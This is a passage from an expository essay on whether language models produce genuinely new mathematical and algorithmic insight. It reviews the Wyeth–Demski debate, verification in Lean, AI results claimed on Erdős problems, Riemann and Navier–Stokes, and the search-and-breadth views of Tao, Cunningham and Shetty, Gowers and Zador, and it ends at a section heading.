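# Whether language models can produce new mathematical and algorithmic insight, and how to test it

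## What counts as a new insight, and how the question arose

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT use this ability to answer questions, write software and set out mathematical arguments. Between 2023 and the end of 2026, systems built on such models went from making modest improvements in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) to proving some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Few people who follow the field now deny that these systems find things nobody had found before. The disagreement is about whether the findings contain new thinking and, if so, whose thinking it is.

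The dispute took its present shape in early 2025. After the researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had produced no novel insight in any science, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, asked readers of an internet forum for counterexamples. He wanted insights that had helped a real scientific or mathematical project and that seemed absent from the training data. Readers offered an immunologist's praise for a model's suggestions, a record in combinatorics from a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch, and a mathematics paper whose human authors credited a model with a conjecture and a cleaner proof. Each candidate drew objections. One reader complained that it was hard to tell what counted as a novel insight, since anyone could argue against any example. A few months later, RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*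 (2025) predicted that the dispute would last a long time because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy words.

### Results, ideas and theories

People mean at least three things by "insight", and prime numbers supply a small example of each.

The weakest grade of insight is a new result, which is a true statement, bound, construction or algorithm that nobody had before. Someone who finds a prime larger than any on record has a new result, even if they only ran a familiar test on one candidate after another.

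A new insight is a step in an argument or algorithm that is not in the literature and that, in experts' judgment, made the result possible. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on one such step, which is to multiply all the primes on any finite list and add one. The rest of the proof is routine, since the resulting number leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list.

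The strongest grade of new insight is a new theory, a set of concepts or methods that opens up many problems at once. For example, in an 1859 paper, Bernhard Riemann studied the primes using the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, govern how the primes are distributed. Number theorists have worked with that connection ever since. The same paper introduced the Riemann hypothesis, which claims that all the zeros that matter here lie on a single vertical line.

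Much of the argument about AI comes from confusing these grades. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's claim. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł calls the implications "staggering", while his colleague Alexander Dunn describes the proof as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Radziwiłł was speaking of what follows from the result and Dunn of the ideas in the proof, so a reader who sees only one of the remarks will get the wrong impression of the other matter. Wyeth's own standard shifted in a similar way. In reply to Demski's readers, he first said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made the conjecture up for the purpose, and then that the standard was the production of conceptual knowledge, which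 such a proof can fail to provide.

Importance is separate from correctness and novelty. RAND's commentary points out that anyone can produce a correct new finding by chaining together a few known facts, and that the hard part is finding one that other researchers care about. A new idea is also hard to define, and rewording the definition doesn't remove the difficulty. If a proof combines two known tools for the first time, the combination may itself be the step that made the result possible. Only people who know both tools can judge whether combining them was a routine thing to try or an inspired one, and they sometimes disagree.

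### How a language-model system works on an open problem

Most of the systems in this debate are agents, meaning language models that work in a loop with tools. The model writes a plan or code, a computer runs the code, and the model receives the output as text and writes the next step. Several copies of one model can work in parallel and read each other's output.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an unusually full account of one such attempt in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model generated and tried 650 approaches, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks against known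 zeros of the zeta function. Such checks take little effort and can show that a proposed formula is false before anyone tries to prove it.

The copies also refereed one another's arguments, searched for counterexamples and proved the main finding again from scratch. They downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied the argument, and Claude worked with another employee to rewrite it in a form that a computer could check line by line. By combining two lines of earlier work, the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. All of this took 31 million tokens of output, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

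The amount of computation used varies widely. For the fluid-flow problem described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had around 10,000 agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI periodically used its coding tool, Codex, to gather each group's most useful findings and passed them on to the others. The agents reached a proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens. A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a release of hundreds of results, which took an average of about three hours each on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost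 at $100 to $1,000 per result.

### Verifiers and Lean

Language models make mistakes, often fluent ones, so a system needs something outside the model to accept or reject its work. This can be a verifier, a computer program that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. In a puzzle from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the goal is to place nine dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. A straight row gives eight pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. The verifier only has to measure the distances and count the pairs that are an inch apart. Using that count as a score, a system can generate millions of candidates and keep the best. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve work roughly this way, except that they generate programs that build the candidates.

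Mathematicians cannot check a proof about infinitely many cases by counting, so they use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An ordinary paper leaves out steps that an expert reader can fill in, but Lean does not allow this. A proof in Lean that the checker accepts is called a formal proof. Lean users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that whatever one person adds to the library stays available to everyone else, so formal proofs get easier to write as more people write them.

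"Lean accepted it" is shorthand for several checks. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the volunteers behind Lean laid out four of them in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- The formal statement has to express the theorem that mathematicians have in mind.
- The code has to compile without errors.
- The code has to prove exactly that statement, and not a near relative of it.
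- Independent checking programs have to accept the finished proof.

Only the first of these needs human judgement, and it is easy to neglect. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the problems in OpenAI's October release had a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at the frontier.

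Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem passed an audit in December 2026 that shows what careful checking involves. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unpacked every definition to confirm that the Lean statement concerned Hilbert spaces. It also rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three separate checkers.

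A certificate of this kind establishes that a statement is true, but not whether anyone had proved it before or whether the proof contains a new idea.

### Terms for judging a claim

The best-known result on a problem, or record, is the strongest bound, construction or algorithm that anyone has published for it. In the nine-dot puzzle, a person who knows only the row has a record of eight to beat. Beating a record means more when others have tried harder to do so. An established problem is one that specialists have worked on for years and that has a documented best-known result. For instance, the benchmark in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose answers a program can verify. A newly defined instance is a problem, or a problem size, that someone made up for a test or a paper. If a researcher invents an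 extra condition for an arrangement of 1,137 dots, the first legal answer is automatically the best known.

Prior art is earlier work that already contains all or most of the solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff celebrated GPT-5 for finding solutions to several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found them in published papers. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports the backlash that followed. Contamination, which is mainly a problem for examinations, is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. The organisers of First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, tried to avoid it. Mathematicians picked ten research questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

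A solve rate is the share of problems solved out of a set fixed before the attempts began. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues report full or partial solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Readers need the total to know how many problems went unsolved.

"Autonomous" has several meanings in this debate, but here it describes work done without a person supplying mathematical or algorithmic ideas along the way. Sumner's messages to Claude were mostly variants of "keep going", so the search for the argument behind the zeta result qualifies. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. OpenAI staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when this one began to look promising, and supplied them with the agents' own solution to a related question. These steps added no human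 mathematics, but people chose where to concentrate the effort, and mathematicians would normally count a good choice of this kind as part of solving a problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the work of the mathematician Levent Alpöge together with Claude, so that proof falls outside the definition.

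### Why the question matters for AI

An exam cannot easily distinguish understanding from memory, because a model may have seen the questions before. RAND's commentary argues that discovery is a better test because nobody can look up an answer that does not yet exist. Mathematics is convenient for this test because a computer can check the answer without a laboratory.

Demski raised his question partly because it bears on forecasts of how soon AI will match human researchers. When OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, it wrote that AI would soon take a serious role in the creative parts of research, "most importantly AI research itself". Much of AI research is a search for better algorithms and training methods. If models can supply new ideas there, each generation of models could speed up work on the next. If they mainly find new results where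 a verifier can score every attempt, the speedup should be more uneven, because many research questions have no such verifier and an experiment may take weeks. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence about what models can do in AI research, though I would not assume that it carries over directly.

### Results that changed the debate

The pace picked up sharply in the summer of 2026, when many mathematicians began to speak of a phase transition in what the models could do, according to Quanta Magazine.

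| Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | FunSearch finds a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in line, a record for the "cap set" problem | Demski |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve improves the best-known result on 23 of 67 problems (published in November) | Quanta Magazine |
| July 2025 | Several models solve five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Quanta Magazine |
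| October 2025 | OpenAI staff announce GPT-5 solutions to Erdős problems that prove to be in published papers | eWeek |
| February 2026 | Models solve more than half of the ten First Proof research questions | Quanta Magazine |
| May 20, 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 | OpenAI |
| August 1, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra model makes ten further advances, three of them on Erdős problems | Quanta Magazine |
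| August 2026 | Claude raises the proven share of zeta zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent | Anthropic |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem | OpenAI |
| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of results, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Quanta Magazine |
| November 20, 2026 | Alpöge, working with Claude, releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Williams |
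| December 2, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem | Go Check Yourself |

### Four views

Most positions on this record belong to one of four families, though individual researchers often hold parts of more than one.

- Language models only recombine what is already known. Wyeth's claim of 2025 is the bluntest version.
- The successes come from search and breadth. Models know nearly every published method and can keep trying them long after a person would give up, a point that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman made to Scientific American after the unit distance result.
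- Models already produce new ideas. The number theorist Arul Shankar said so of the same result, in a comment that OpenAI published with it.
- Insight means human understanding. For De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so a correct answer that enlightens nobody falls short.

These camps disagree first about whether the decisive steps came from the literature, the people involved or the model. They also disagree about whether AI-found algorithms, or the solutions to famous problems, needed any new idea. Two further disputes are how often models succeed when someone else fixes the list of problems in advance, and what a fair test would be. One proposed test would ignore newly defined instances and count only improvements to the best-known results on problems that specialists have studied for years.

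## The view that language models only recombine what is already known

Wyeth (2025), a theoretical computer scientist, put this view bluntly in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*. He wrote that language models had "never done anything important" and had proved no theorem that anyone cared about. In his view, they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite apparently having memorised more than any person could. He concluded that models lacked some of the functions that make up intelligence, and guessed that researchers would need decades to supply them.

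The argument is persuasive mainly because models know so much and had discovered so little with it. One reader objected that hardly any humans make important discoveries either. Wyeth replied that the failure is more surprising in a model, because a model knows far more than any person and so must be missing something else. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also asked, as the essay *LLM Daydreaming* restates it, why no model had made a major breakthrough despite vast knowledge and high test scores. Tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022, so a few examples ought to have turned up. This argument from the absence of examples was fair in early 2025, but a single clear example would refute it.

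### The examples offered in reply

Demski thought he might have such an example. He had heard of a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis until a model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change to the setup, which worked. The chemist assumed the idea came from somewhere on the internet, but could not find it there even knowing what to look for. Wyeth later answered that models may suggest a great many ideas, and that people only pass on the stories in which one worked.

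The other candidates had similar problems. Google's AI co-scientist proposed five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched an unpublished finding by the microbiologist José Penadés and his team. A reader then found that the team had published a related result and given it to the system. Wyeth thought FunSearch was far from a central case because its engineers had tuned the model for mathematics and used it as one part of a larger search. The mathematics paper credited a model with a cleaner proof, but its human authors had proved the result first and picked the model's version out of many wrong ones. Wyeth conceded that this paper changed his view slightly.

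One of Demski's readers thought this way of scoring was unfair to the models, because mathematicians also think up several half-formed generalisations and keep only the one that proves useful. If a model supplies the candidates and a person filters them, the reader argued, the two have produced the insight together. People who credit only the human until a model can do the whole job will see gradual progress as a sudden jump. The reader predicted well how mathematicians would describe the summer of 2026.

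### One insight or a steady supply

In response to Wyeth's objection about luck, another participant in the discussion argued that it matters little whether a model has ever had an insight, since that could happen by chance. The more important question was whether anyone can get a model to produce and recognize insights on its own, about as often as human scientists do. Demski agreed that this was a more sensible basis for forecasts, but pointed out that Wyeth had made the stronger claim that no model had ever had an insight.

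Wyeth still held part of that claim, saying that models could not do a specific kind of thinking. More attempts and more computation won't help if models lack a capacity outright, but they should help, as should better training, if models merely succeed rarely. The record since then looks much more like models succeeding rarely at first and then more often. OpenAI's October release alone contained hundreds of solutions, too many to explain by luck, and Leech and colleagues report that the company classes 63 percent of them as complete.

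### The argument from training data

Behind the claim about the record is an argument about why models should be unable to do better. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model gets its abilities from predicting text that people wrote.
2. It therefore handles a new question by interpolating, which means filling in the space between things already in that text.
3. Interpolation cannot reach an idea outside the span of what people have written, where the span is everything one can build by combining the pieces.
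4. So models will not have new ideas.

How plausible this view is depends on what a model learns from its training text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "deflationary" account, on which models in effect tally how often words follow one another. Such a model completes "The best pet is a" with "dog" because people usually do. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives an example that counts against this account. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. Word frequencies would favour 11, so the model has to work out that the rule is to add the two numbers and then add one.

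Wyeth, who never held the tallying view, pictured human knowledge as a net stretched through the space of possible questions. The net is fairly dense, but almost every question falls between its strands. To answer one, the model finds a nearby strand and applies the kind of reasoning it learned there. In this picture, a model reuses methods as well as sentences, so it can solve problems it has never seen, as long as somebody has already written down a suitable method.

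Good evidence supported this when he wrote and for some time afterwards. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed how models attempt proofs in an interview with Epoch AI before the unit distance result. He said that a model asked to prove something in algebraic geometry mostly looks in the literature for the statement, or something close to it, and then adds a step or two. In combinatorics he saw more of a real attempt at a proof. The solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 had found in published papers were also consistent with this view.

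Demski replied that text contains more information than anyone has stated in it. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no document in that training set did so. Scientific literature is full of similarly scattered facts, and some of them may jointly imply things that nobody has noticed. The experiment shows that models can draw such inferences, but it doesn't show that they can discover anything new this way, because the location of Paris was already known.

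### Reasoning in writing, and learning from a verifier

Wyeth also gave a mechanical reason for expecting models to stay near the net. He argued that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which doesn't encourage deliberation, and that the model does a fixed amount of computation per token, which leaves no room for it. A reader pointed out that a model can reuse its computation for one token when it processes later ones, and that training also shapes that computation to be useful later. Wyeth accepted the correction and said it invalidated "a fairly load-bearing part" of his account.

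Another reader then pointed out that the number of layers in the network still limits how many steps of computation can follow one another before the model has to produce a word. To think for longer, it must write its thoughts down and read them back. Wyeth strongly suspected that this could not work well enough, because turning a rich thought into discrete symbols loses too much. This was probably his most consequential error, since the systems of 2026 do much of their thinking this way. He later wrote that he had underestimated how far it would scale.

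Reinforcement learning challenges the argument more directly, because it lets a model learn from more than human text. The model attempts a problem, a verifier scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. If the model produces an argument that no person has written, and the verifier accepts it, training can reinforce it. Wyeth knew about this in February 2025, but he expected it to work only on a narrow class of tasks that would include coding assistance but not discoveries.

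People in the surrounding discussion disagreed about how far such training could go. One imagined a model that trains on open problems with a proof checker and fails until it learns to set itself easier problems along the way, some of them new and interesting. Another answered that training might never find an ability, even a useful one, just as animals never evolved telepathy. A further objection was that no score comparable to a proof checker's can confirm that a new framework, such as category theory, is worth having.

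The objection about scoring has held up best. It gives a reason to expect models to get good at proving things well before they get good at inventing concepts, which is roughly what observers reported by mid-2026. But if a new concept makes hard theorems easier to prove, a model that invents it will solve more problems, so training will indirectly reward the concept.

### Whether recombination can be new

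Interpolation never leaves the span of existing ideas, more or less by definition, but that span may contain nearly everything worth finding. Litt told Epoch AI that there is a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, and that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together. He added that his own work seldom depends on one brilliant idea and usually needs months of immersion. If mathematicians develop new techniques this way, then they too only recombine what is already known.

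*LLM Daydreaming* proposes a procedure based on this point. A program would pick two concepts at random from a large store, have one model look for a connection and have another judge whether it is any good. The program would add good connections to the store, where they could be combined with everything else. A store of a million concepts contains about 500 billion pairs, and each addition creates another million. Nearly all of these pairs are worthless, so the obstacles are the cost of the search and the difficulty of recognising good connections. Such a search might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, according to a guess in the essay.

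The same essay attributes the lack of breakthroughs partly to developers freezing models after training. Frozen models, like people who cannot form new memories, stay "trapped in their prior knowledge". Teams of agents can partly get around this limitation during a run, but what they learn does not carry over to the next problem unless somebody saves it or trains a model on it.

Defenders of the view can also make it untestable by defining "recombination" too broadly. If the word covers anything that could be assembled from human writing by steps of any degree of abstraction, no possible proof would count against the view. To make it testable, its defenders have to specify in advance something that models will not do.

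### From no new results to no new theory

Wyeth did name results that would change his mind. His first answer to Demski's readers was the proof of a genuine open conjecture. He also told a commenter that a correct and reasonably interesting paper in pure mathematics with a model as its main contributor "would completely change my mind". The unit distance result of May 2026 met both conditions, so claims that models cannot produce new results are now false. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, in a comment that OpenAI published, called it "an outstanding achievement" that settled a long-standing open problem.

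Wyeth had begun to change his mind well before then. In September 2025 GPT-5 supplied a key step in a proof by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Wyeth wrote that anything slightly more convincing would be enough for him. Later that year he said his account was not holding up very well, although he still saw no very convincing original insights. In 2026, after losing a bet about the pace of AI progress, he wrote that the predictions in his original post were probably wrong. He now thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive very soon.

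Many people who admire the results still hold a weaker form of the view, that models have so far mostly applied known techniques rather than developed new theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, as of July 2026, describes AI contributions to mathematics as highly significant, but says that even the most impressive of them had consisted of applying known techniques. It says that a model that developed "new theory from whole cloth" to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* says the same of the unit distance proof, but warns that this might change. According to a reader's comment under Back of Mind's *it's in the literature*, Litt had also seen little sign in February 2026 of models building theory on their own.

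Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, or 21 percent, and models now prove many general statements. This weakens the suspicion that the pattern comes from the kind of problem models solve. The unit distance result was a counterexample, and several experts told Scientific American that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer, since such proofs usually need insights that carry over to other problems. The count doesn't settle whether the models' proofs contain new theory, because a general proof can also rest entirely on familiar methods.

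The weaker claim also sets a standard that few professional mathematicians meet, since few ever create a theory. A model could fall short of it and still do most of what mathematicians do. Evidence about what models have not yet done also goes out of date quickly. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August 2026 that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution the following month.

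### What would refute the weaker claim

A convincing refutation of this view would need a concept or method that a model introduced without a person suggesting it, that specialists could not find in the literature, and that they then used on several problems besides the one it came from. A new definition would not be enough, because a short script can print thousands of definitions by pairing known properties, and some would surely be new.

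A proof by GPT-5.4 Pro comes fairly close. It settled a 1966 conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Mathematicians, with further help from models, developed its approach into a method that resolved several related conjectures. Since people did much of that development, a sceptic can still say that they built any theory here from the model's clever technique.

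Epoch AI notes that nobody can know in advance which open problems require new theory, so someone has to study each solution afterwards. Nobody has yet done this for the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Those lines might contain a new theory or an enormous assembly of old techniques. If they do contain a new theory, someone would still have to establish whether it came from Alpöge or from Claude.

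## The view that the successes come from search and breadth

If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns out to be an assembly of old techniques, someone still has to explain why generations of mathematicians failed to find it. One explanation is that no person knows the methods of every field or has time to try them all, while a language model has been trained on much of the literature and can run as thousands of copies. On this view, models succeed by trying many known methods, and most of the problems they solve were easy but neglected.

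This view combines two claims, one about how models work and one about which problems they solve. The events of 2026 count much more strongly against the second claim, that models solve neglected problems, than against the first.

### Jumping and climbing

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an influential version of the view in March 2026, in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. He said that AI models excel at breadth and human experts at depth. He compared open problems to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high and others a mile. Mathematicians climb by looking for partial routes and leaving markers for one another. AI tools are more like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They sometimes crash or jump the wrong way, but if people use them across the whole range, they will clear the lowest walls. Tao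 said they could not jump a little way, find a handhold and start again from there.

His main evidence was the record on the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems. AI had helped to solve about 50 of them, and some 600 were still open. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned each of these once or twice, and anyone who tried one had not written up the attempt. The solutions often combined an obscure technique with another published result.

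Tao also said that in systematic studies an AI tool solves any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time. That figure could mean two things. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance on every problem, 100 attempts would solve about 63 percent of the list, and anyone with enough money could solve most of it. If instead the model can solve only 1 percent of the problems, running it again would achieve almost nothing. Tao's other remarks support the second reading. He knew of three attempts to run frontier models on every Erdős problem, and they had produced no further solution by AI alone. With independent chances of 1 percent, three passes over 600 problems should have produced about 18 solutions.

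People outside the companies rarely see the failures. Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August 2026, at under $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison, 2026). If 2 percent of attempts succeeded at $2,000 per attempt, each solution would cost $100,000 with the failures included.

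A system with a low success rate can still be very useful. AlphaEvolve matched the best-known result on 36 of its 67 problems and beat it on others. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each. Patel similarly suggested to Tao that once models reach a given level, they can attempt every problem at that level, which no human expert can do. Tao agreed, and thought mathematicians should start designing very broad classes of problems to take advantage of this breadth.

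The claim that models cannot hold on to partial progress has held up less well. In late 2025, Ernest Ryu, an optimisation theorist, had to do this for ChatGPT when he asked it about a question that had been open for 42 years. He kept the correct fragments of its wrong proofs and fed them back until he had a complete proof. By September 2026, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents were passing useful findings between groups without a mathematician relaying them, which looks much more like building on partial progress.

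### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turned the metaphor of low-hanging fruit into a formula. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and they were interested in people and agents improving the same algorithm. Each possible improvement is an apple on a tree. They make three main assumptions:

- People can find apples at any height, but agents can only find those below a certain height. The share of apples within the agents' reach is λ.
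- Each dollar finds a fixed fraction of the apples that remain within reach, so returns diminish as the tree empties. The rate is r for people and s for agents, and agents are faster per dollar.
- No new apples grow, and finding one apple does not make it easier to find another.

If people cost h in total and agents cost a, the share of apples left on the tree is

**λ · e^(−rh − sa) + (1 − λ) · e^(−rh)**

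The part before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the rest covers the high apples, which only people can reach. Spending more on agents shrinks the low part towards zero but doesn't change the high part.

For example, suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal value and agents can reach half of them, so λ is 0.5. Let spending come in units of $10,000, with s = 1 and r = 0.1. The table gives the average number of improvements found at each budget.

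| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 32 | 10 | 32 |
| $20,000 | 43 | 18 | 43 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 39 | 58 |
| $100,000 | 50 | 63 | 75 |
| $200,000 | 50 | 86 | 91 |

Agents start much faster, but people overtake them at just under $70,000. The best plan is to pay for agents until another dollar spent on them finds no more than a dollar spent on people, and then to switch. Setting the two returns equal gives the amount to spend on agents:

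**a = (1/s) · ln[λ(s − r) / ((1 − λ)r)]**

Here that is ln 9, or about 2.2 units, so the first $22,000 should go to agents and the rest to people, however large the budget is.

If this view is right, an agent run twice should find far fewer than twice as many improvements. In the example, the agent finds 43 with the first $20,000 and six more with the next $20,000. An agent should also get further when it starts from good human work. If people have already found 50 improvements, about 25 of those left are within an agent's reach, so it can bring the total to 75. It stops at 50 if it starts from nothing. An agent can therefore beat the best human result on a problem and still be unable to replace the humans.

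When people take over again, each dollar they spend removes the same fraction of what remains as before. The agents have moved the work forward once without making people any faster. A new model with a longer reach then produces another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models so often and human discoveries make new ones possible for agents.

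They also sketch a version in which the tree is AI research itself, so picking apples makes the next generation of agents taller. Progress sustains itself if each doubling of the agents' ability leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which nobody knows.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes mostly from machine learning. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training code over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, people contributed a new optimiser that cut the time by 21 percent, while two patches from AI systems each saved about 1 percent. Cunningham and Shetty are vague about how far agents could get in March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional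 work in one place and about a month in another.

The main weakness of the model is that it defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so anyone can explain a success afterwards by saying the apple was low. The model does predict the shape of the curve and the poor return on a second run, but the formula gives no way to tell in advance which problems are out of reach. The assumption that apples are independent is also doubtful in mathematics, where one lemma often makes the next theorem possible. Cunningham and Shetty mention both kinds of dependence but leave them out of the formula.

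### Gowers on what models are good at

By August 2026 models were solving problems that were clearly not neglected, and most of the famous solutions were counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* suggested that this was because someone looking for a counterexample needs only one object and can keep guessing until they find it. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and another Fields medallist, had considered this explanation and found it too simple.

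Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, points out that the logical form of a statement doesn't determine whether its solution is an example or a proof. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) that differ about as much as two such spaces can. Both results have the form "there is a constant such that, for every n, certain objects exist", but mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. People trying to prove a general statement also spend much of their time looking for things that may not exist, such as a useful intermediate property.

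Gowers looked at methods of finding examples. Some suit a system with wide knowledge and great speed, which can test every standard example, or pick an object at random and show that it probably works. Other methods require a sense of whether the work is going well. A mathematician may leave an object almost unspecified, start proving that it has the right properties, and fill in the details as they are needed for the proof. Or they may make a guess, work out why it fails, and repair it. Gowers suspected that models were good at finding examples because they were good at the first kind of method, which also yields proofs.

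Experts' reactions gave him some support. Experts were often amazed that a model had solved a problem, but when they read the solution, they found that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

Gowers thinks people still have an advantage in what he calls "nose", the ability to tell that a line of attack is getting somewhere. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible continuations. A computer can search the million possible paths of six steps, but not the 10^20 paths of 20 steps. Someone who can reject eight of the ten options at each step has only about a million 20-step paths to consider. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often wrote that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions had led to no obvious progress.

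He gave two reasons why models might not pick up this skill easily. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models seldom see how anyone chose a direction, and a model that can search quickly has less need to be selective. He suggested penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends. Still, he thought models would probably close the gap quite soon.

### Deep Blue and a map of five proofs

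The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's part in the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more positions than a person can. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", as quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Zador adds in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that a search for a proof is broad as well as deep, and that only a system trained on the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

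He tried to measure the width. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then sorted the files of five Lean proofs into those fields using the names of the files and the results in them. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from work with AI. The other three were human proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers with few distinct sums.

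Zador reports two measures. "Fields covered" is an effective number, so a proof spread evenly over four fields scores four, and one that touches four but stays mostly in one scores less. "Dependencies across fields" is the share of dependencies between steps in which a step in one field uses a step from another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 fields and 29 percent.

This is a nice idea but rather weak evidence. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting. For Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, the software used only file names. The sample is just five proofs, which differ in subject as well as in who found them. Williams says the Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written, and a longer proof has more room for other fields. Part of the breadth may just be background theory that had to be built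 in the code before the argument could start.

Even a perfect map would not settle the main question of whether a machine found a proof with many links between fields by trying every combination or by recognizing which two fields belonged together.

### Tao's forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis

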